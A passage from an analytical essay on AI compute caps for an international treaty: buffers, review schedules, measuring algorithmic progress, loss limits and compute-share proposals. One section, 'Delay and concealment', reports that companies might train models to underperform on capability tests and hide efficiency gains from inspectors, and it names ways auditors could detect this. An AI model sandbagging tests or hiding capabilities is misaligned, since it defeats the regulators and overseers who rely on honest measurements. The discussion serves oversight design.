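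Each rate comes from applying one of the accepted risks to Ho's guess. Even the lowest borrowed risk, 17%, is more than three times the 5% used above.

The comparison with carbon fails in two ways. Governments chose the 1.5°C limit and can measure the temperature, so they are uncertain only about how the climate responds to emissions. With a compute cap, both the limit and how capabilities respond to compute are unknown. Warming also rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, so a small overshoot does little extra harm, but exceeding the compute at which a model becomes dangerous could do most of the harm at once. A budget published as a list of probabilities would still suit a treaty, because it would show negotiators how much compute they could permit at each level of risk.

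### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The closest precedent is the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy (2023), in which the company committed not to train models beyond certain danger thresholds until it had the right safeguards in place. It designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached a threshold, aiming for a 6× buffer in effective compute. It would test a model after every 4× increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

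The buffer exceeded the testing interval because a model might narrowly pass one test and then grow almost 4× in effective compute before the next. With a 6× buffer, it would still be about 1.5× below the real threshold (6 ÷ 4), which left some room for training to continue while staff ran the tests. The company planned to track effective compute through measures such as a model's prediction error.

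A 6× margin under a fixed cap would last about nine months if algorithmic progress ran at 10× a year, and under six months at 50×. Anthropic's design avoided this weakness by tying its tests to effective compute rather than to dates, so faster progress would have triggered them sooner. Regulators could copy this only if they could measure effective compute at every developer.

Anthropic dropped the 6× figure in October 2024 but kept the 4× testing interval. In the change log of its current policy, Anthropic says that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Under Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic sets no buffer in effective compute and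 asks developers for strong arguments that the risk is low once models reach particular capabilities.

Anthropic's 6× buffer differs from a cap because a company can test its model partway through training and stop, whereas a cap has to work before training begins and without a test. Anthropic could also change its buffer without anyone's consent. But the company had full access to its models and still couldn't tell whether the buffer was really 6×, so treaty drafters should expect to do worse. If their estimate of the dangerous level had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a cap set at one-sixth of the estimate would have a 22% chance of permitting a dangerous model on the first day.

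## Revising the schedule as evidence arrives

A schedule that runs for years without correction needs a large margin for error. Regular reviews allow a smaller margin, because a wrong estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress would stand for only a few months. How much reviews help depends on how accurately and how soon officials can measure progress, and on what happens to the cap when the parties disagree.

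### What a review buys

Suppose a cap falls 10× a year, the centre of Ho's 2026 guess, and every t years the parties reset it to match the efficiency gain that inspectors have measured. Each reset cancels the drift so far, so the headroom has to cover only the drift before the next one. For a 95% chance that it does, the headroom must be at least

10^(1.645 × 0.545 × t),

where 0.545 is the standard deviation of Ho's guess in orders of magnitude a year. With a review every six months, this comes to 10^0.45, or about 2.8×. With no review for three years, it comes to about 490×.

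| Time between resets | Headroom if the pace is steady | If a third of the variance comes from yearly changes | If the pace is steady but measurements are six months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7× | 2.1× | 4.7× |
| 6 months | 2.8× | 3.3× | 7.9× |
| 1 year | 7.9× | 7.9× | 22× |
| 2 years | 62× | 43× | 175× |

Changes in the pace of algorithmic progress add to the risk over short periods, when a burst has no time to average out. Old measurements add further risk, so a treaty with quarterly reviews and six-month-old data needs more headroom than one with half-yearly reviews and current data.

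The 95% applies to a single period. If the pace in each half-year were an independent draw from Ho's guess, the chance that progress would use up the headroom in at least one of six periods would be 26%, and the parties would need 4.5× headroom instead of 2.8× to bring that back to 5%. If the pace is steady, the parties learn much about it at the first review, and the later periods are safer.

Reviews can correct a wrong estimate of the average pace of algorithmic progress, but they don't protect against a sudden breakthrough. Another advance as large as the transformer (9.6×) would exceed 2.8× of headroom no matter how often the parties met. The case for starting the cap about ten times below the dangerous level therefore holds even with frequent reviews.

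### What better measurement is worth

Halving the standard deviation of Ho's guess lowers the decline rate from 50× a year to about 22× for a 9:1 cost ratio, and from 79× to 28× for 19:1. If costs are linear, it also halves the expected loss from choosing the rate under uncertainty. Changing the cost ratio can't do this, because it only shifts the loss from one kind of error to the other.

The measurement needed for this is less precise than it sounds. If Ho's guess has standard deviation σ and an independent measurement of the yearly rate has standard deviation e, the combined estimate has variance

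1 / (1/σ² + 1/e²).

This is a quarter of σ² when e = σ/√3, or 0.315 orders of magnitude (roughly a factor of two). The three Llama families in the 2025 benchmark study had a spread of 0.38, which is not much larger. But Ho had already read that study when he made his guess, so a planner can't count it again and needs a measurement from new data.

Measurement also moves the centre of the estimate. A measurement precise enough to halve σ gets three-quarters of the weight, and Ho's guess gets one-quarter. If inspectors measured progress of 10× a year, the 9:1 rate would fall to 22×, and if they measured 3×, it would fall to 9×. If they measured 30×, it would rise to 51×, slightly stricter than before any measurement. Advocates and opponents of a strict cap can therefore both support better measurement without knowing which side it will favour.

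### What inspectors could measure

The most obvious source of evidence is the training runs that developers would have to declare under MIRI's draft agreement. Inspectors could repeat Scher's method with recorded compute instead of estimates, which would remove one of the largest sources of error in his data. But they would see a new training method only after a developer had used it in a run large enough to declare.

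An agency could also train its own reference model every six months, using the best methods available, the same compute each time, say 10²³ FLOP, and the same tests. If it had first trained the original design at several sizes, it could convert each rise in score into the compute that the new methods save. Whitfill recommends this kind of controlled experiment, which avoids the selection bias he found in published results. By MIRI's figure of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP, each run would cost around $100,000. However, the agency would then have an up-to-date recipe for efficient training, which the treaty is mainly meant to keep from spreading, and MIRI's ban on research into better training methods would need an exception for this work.

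Benchmark indices cost less than reference runs and capture post-training gains that a simple run might miss. AI Futures Project recommends a single measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with some private tests added so that companies can't tune their models to the questions. Researchers have struggled to separate the effects of better methods from those of larger runs, but a cap makes this easier because it fixes the size of the largest run. Most of any rise in the best legal model's score must then come from methods and data. A rising score would show that the cap was falling too slowly, though perhaps not by exactly how much.

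### Delay and concealment

Efficiency gains show up late in measurements. A researcher finds one, the company tests it in small runs, trains a full model with it and then spends weeks or months on post-training. Outsiders learn of it later still. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had sped up, more than a year after the change began. OpenAI disclosed in the same month that its pre-training progress had accelerated steeply during 2026. If the true pace is 50× a year and the cap falls 10× a year, each six months of delay multiplies the drift by 2.2.

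Developers would also have a reason to hide progress, since reporting a better method would lower their cap. AI Futures Project expects similar concealment under its own proposal, with companies training models to underperform on tests of AI research ability. It thinks auditors could catch this by fine-tuning the models on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the companies' research for signs of such training. Under a compute cap, a developer could also waste compute in its declared runs to make its methods look inefficient.

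Some of this is preventable. If the agency bases its estimate on the run that reaches a given score with the least compute, one candid developer is enough to reveal the pace, whereas with an average, every company that withheld its progress would lower the estimate. Evaluators who work inside a company with an employee's access could also see a method before any declared run uses it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The arrangement is voluntary and covers only one company, and evaluators can see only the work that staff put on systems open to them.

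The treaty can also give developers a reason to share evidence about the pace of algorithmic progress. If the cap falls at the rate implied by the 90th percentile of the current estimate until new evidence narrows that estimate, developers who want a slower decline have to help produce the evidence. They would then be tempted to supply misleading evidence, so any slowdown should depend on the agency's own reference runs.

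### What happens when the parties disagree

Neither Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty nor MIRI's draft agreement sets a rate of decline, so the threshold stays the same if a review ends in disagreement or, under MIRI's draft, if the United States or China vetoes a change. A government that wants a looser cap therefore only has to refuse to lower it.

An automatic decline reverses this. The next table shows how much the permitted effective compute would change during a two-year deadlock.

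| Efficiency rate (a year) | Cap stays where it is | Cap keeps falling 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 0.09× |
| 10× | 100× | 1× |
| 50× | 2,500× | 25× |

The automatic decline does better in the bottom two rows and is too strict in the top one. It is the better default for anyone who thinks a cap that is too loose is worse than one that is too strict. But it gives the blocking power to whichever government wants the strictest cap, and the others may leave if they have no way to slow the decline. It also needs a floor, such as 10²² FLOP, so that a long deadlock doesn't lower the cap far enough to restrict ordinary users.

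A compromise is for the treaty to set a formula for lowering the cap instead of a fixed rate. At each review, a technical committee would update its estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving, and the cap would fall at an agreed percentile of that estimate without a vote. A majority could pause the decline until the next review, but all the main parties would have to agree to raise the cap. Governments would negotiate the percentile once, and later disputes would mostly be about evidence.

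The parties would rarely need to raise the cap, because pausing its decline also corrects for a decline that was too fast. Suppose the cap has fallen at a rate of 50× a year for six months. If algorithms actually improved at 10× a year, the cap is now 2.2 times too strict, and further progress will make up the difference during a pause of about four months. If they improved at 3× a year, the cap is 4.1 times too strict and the pause would have to last 15 months, which is long enough to justify raising the cap instead.

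Any raise should be much smaller than the headroom. With 2.8× of headroom, a mistaken raise of 2.8× takes the cap to the dangerous level, and a later review can't recall a model trained in the meantime. Limiting raises to 1.5× per review would leave about 1.9× of headroom if the evidence turned out to be wrong. Two such raises, six months apart, would correct just over half of a 4.1-fold error on a logarithmic scale, while continued progress in methods would correct most of the rest.

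### Limiting results instead of compute

A rule that limits what models can do doesn't require a forecast of algorithmic efficiency, because the limit stays the same even if better methods let developers reach it with less compute. Several proposals for such rules appeared in the second half of 2026.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, the measure of text prediction used in the eight-month estimate, and gives OpenAI's figures. Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can monitor AI behaviour better. For example, he would consider it sufficient to develop a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

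OpenAI tracks a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, the first model that could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to settle long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

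He also thinks that AI systems could bring a great many basic advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. This is his best argument against relying on a schedule, since any schedule based on past rates would lag behind such rapid progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency.

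Unlike most tests of capability, perplexity is easy for developers to calculate throughout training, so they could stop a run when perplexity reached the limit. But inspectors would need access to the run to verify this. A cloud provider can count a customer's chips from outside but can't see the model's perplexity. A perplexity limit also can't block a run before it starts, as a compute cap can.

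Post-training is the more serious weakness of a loss limit. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If the length of tasks that models can complete followed METR's seven-month doubling, it grew roughly 30-fold in that time. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that growth. So a loss limit would also loosen over time, and regulators would have to forecast post-training progress instead of efficiency.

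Comparing companies is also difficult, because OpenAI measures its models on a held-out sample of its own code, which other companies don't have, and developers divide text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz suggests starting with each company's own trend. That would show whether a company was speeding up, but a treaty needs one limit for everybody, so it also needs a common test set that no developer can train on. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible, because OpenAI admits that its sample is small.

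No one knows the lowest loss that a model could reach. As models approach that floor, smaller reductions in loss will mean larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced limits would permit larger and larger jumps. The first limit is just as hard to set. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave neither a value nor a starting date. He says that earlier abilities did not appear at predictable loss values, so a loss limit removes the uncertainty about efficiency but not about the loss at which models become dangerous.

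OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing limits on how far AI may surpass people that developers could raise in steps, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Before each step, a company would have to show that it could protect against the risks of the next level, starting with whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. By the same account, the statement does not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal therefore includes almost no enforcement, which is a bigger weakness than any flaw in the metric.

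UA.News reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considered two ways for a law to slow the most powerful models in a proposal addressed to American lawmakers. The law could limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, or it could forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain capability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second and would let a government agency set the thresholds. A capability threshold avoids choosing a compute figure that better methods would make obsolete.

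It also means that the agency often has to act after a model has been trained. A risk assessment before training, which Amodei also wants the law to require, can only predict what the model will be able to do. By the time tests confirm that a model is above the threshold, its parameters exist and someone could steal them. Amodei accepts more of this risk than advocates of a cap do because he believes that companies can build AI safely, and he describes halting development as infeasible and undesirable.

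Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. That objection applies equally to the OpenAI proposals, since neither binds a foreign government. An international cap would at least cover both countries if they signed it.

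Another part of Amodei's plan would slow algorithmic progress itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four successive generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit. AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which companies may use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Rules like these would not replace a compute cap, but they would make the fastest rates in Ho's range less likely, and those rates account for most of the safety margin.

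### Adjusting compute shares to measured capability

The AI Futures Project's main proposal, from August 2026, would adjust limits on compute according to how fast AI capabilities grow. American companies would have to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving up to 5% for making models more capable. The government would test the companies' internal models, raising the minimums if capabilities grew too quickly and lowering them if they grew too slowly. It would not have to know whether the growth came from algorithms, data or chips.

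Enforcement depends mainly on auditors and publication. Companies would have to publish the results of their safety research, so a company that used that share to improve capabilities would be paying for work that benefits its rivals. The safety minimum would start at around 5% while officials found out whether this worked. Companies could also evade the customer share, for example by paying an outside firm to generate training data with their models, so the proposal would forbid buying such data or training on customers' conversations.

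A percentage is a weak limit when the total is growing. If a company's computing power grew 4× a year, 5% of it would equal 20% of the original total after one year and 80% after two. Officials would have to keep lowering the percentage just to hold the permitted amount constant. The proposal also sets no ceiling on the size of a training run, so a company could use its entire 5% on one very large run, even though the proposal aims to delay dangerous capabilities.

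For an international version, AI Futures Project expects governments to also demand greater access to one another's companies, devices attached to chips to verify how they are used, and early action against secret data centres. Its proposal would be more complicated to verify than a compute cap, which only requires inspectors to find large clusters and add up the computation they performed.

### Using results inside a compute cap

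A treaty could use both a compute cap and a limit on training loss, because the cap depends on a forecast and the loss limit is hard to check before training. Developers could start only runs that fit under the cap, and would have to stop a run when it reached the loss limit. Suppose the cap starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount that methods available on the first day need to reach the loss limit, and falls 10× a year. Six months later, the cap is 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer then reaches the loss limit with only 10²³ FLOP, methods have improved tenfold in half a year, about three times as much as the schedule allowed for. The run would have to stop, and inspectors would have a measurement that justified lowering the cap at once instead of waiting for the next review. They would still need to test finished models for gains from post-training, which the loss doesn't measure.
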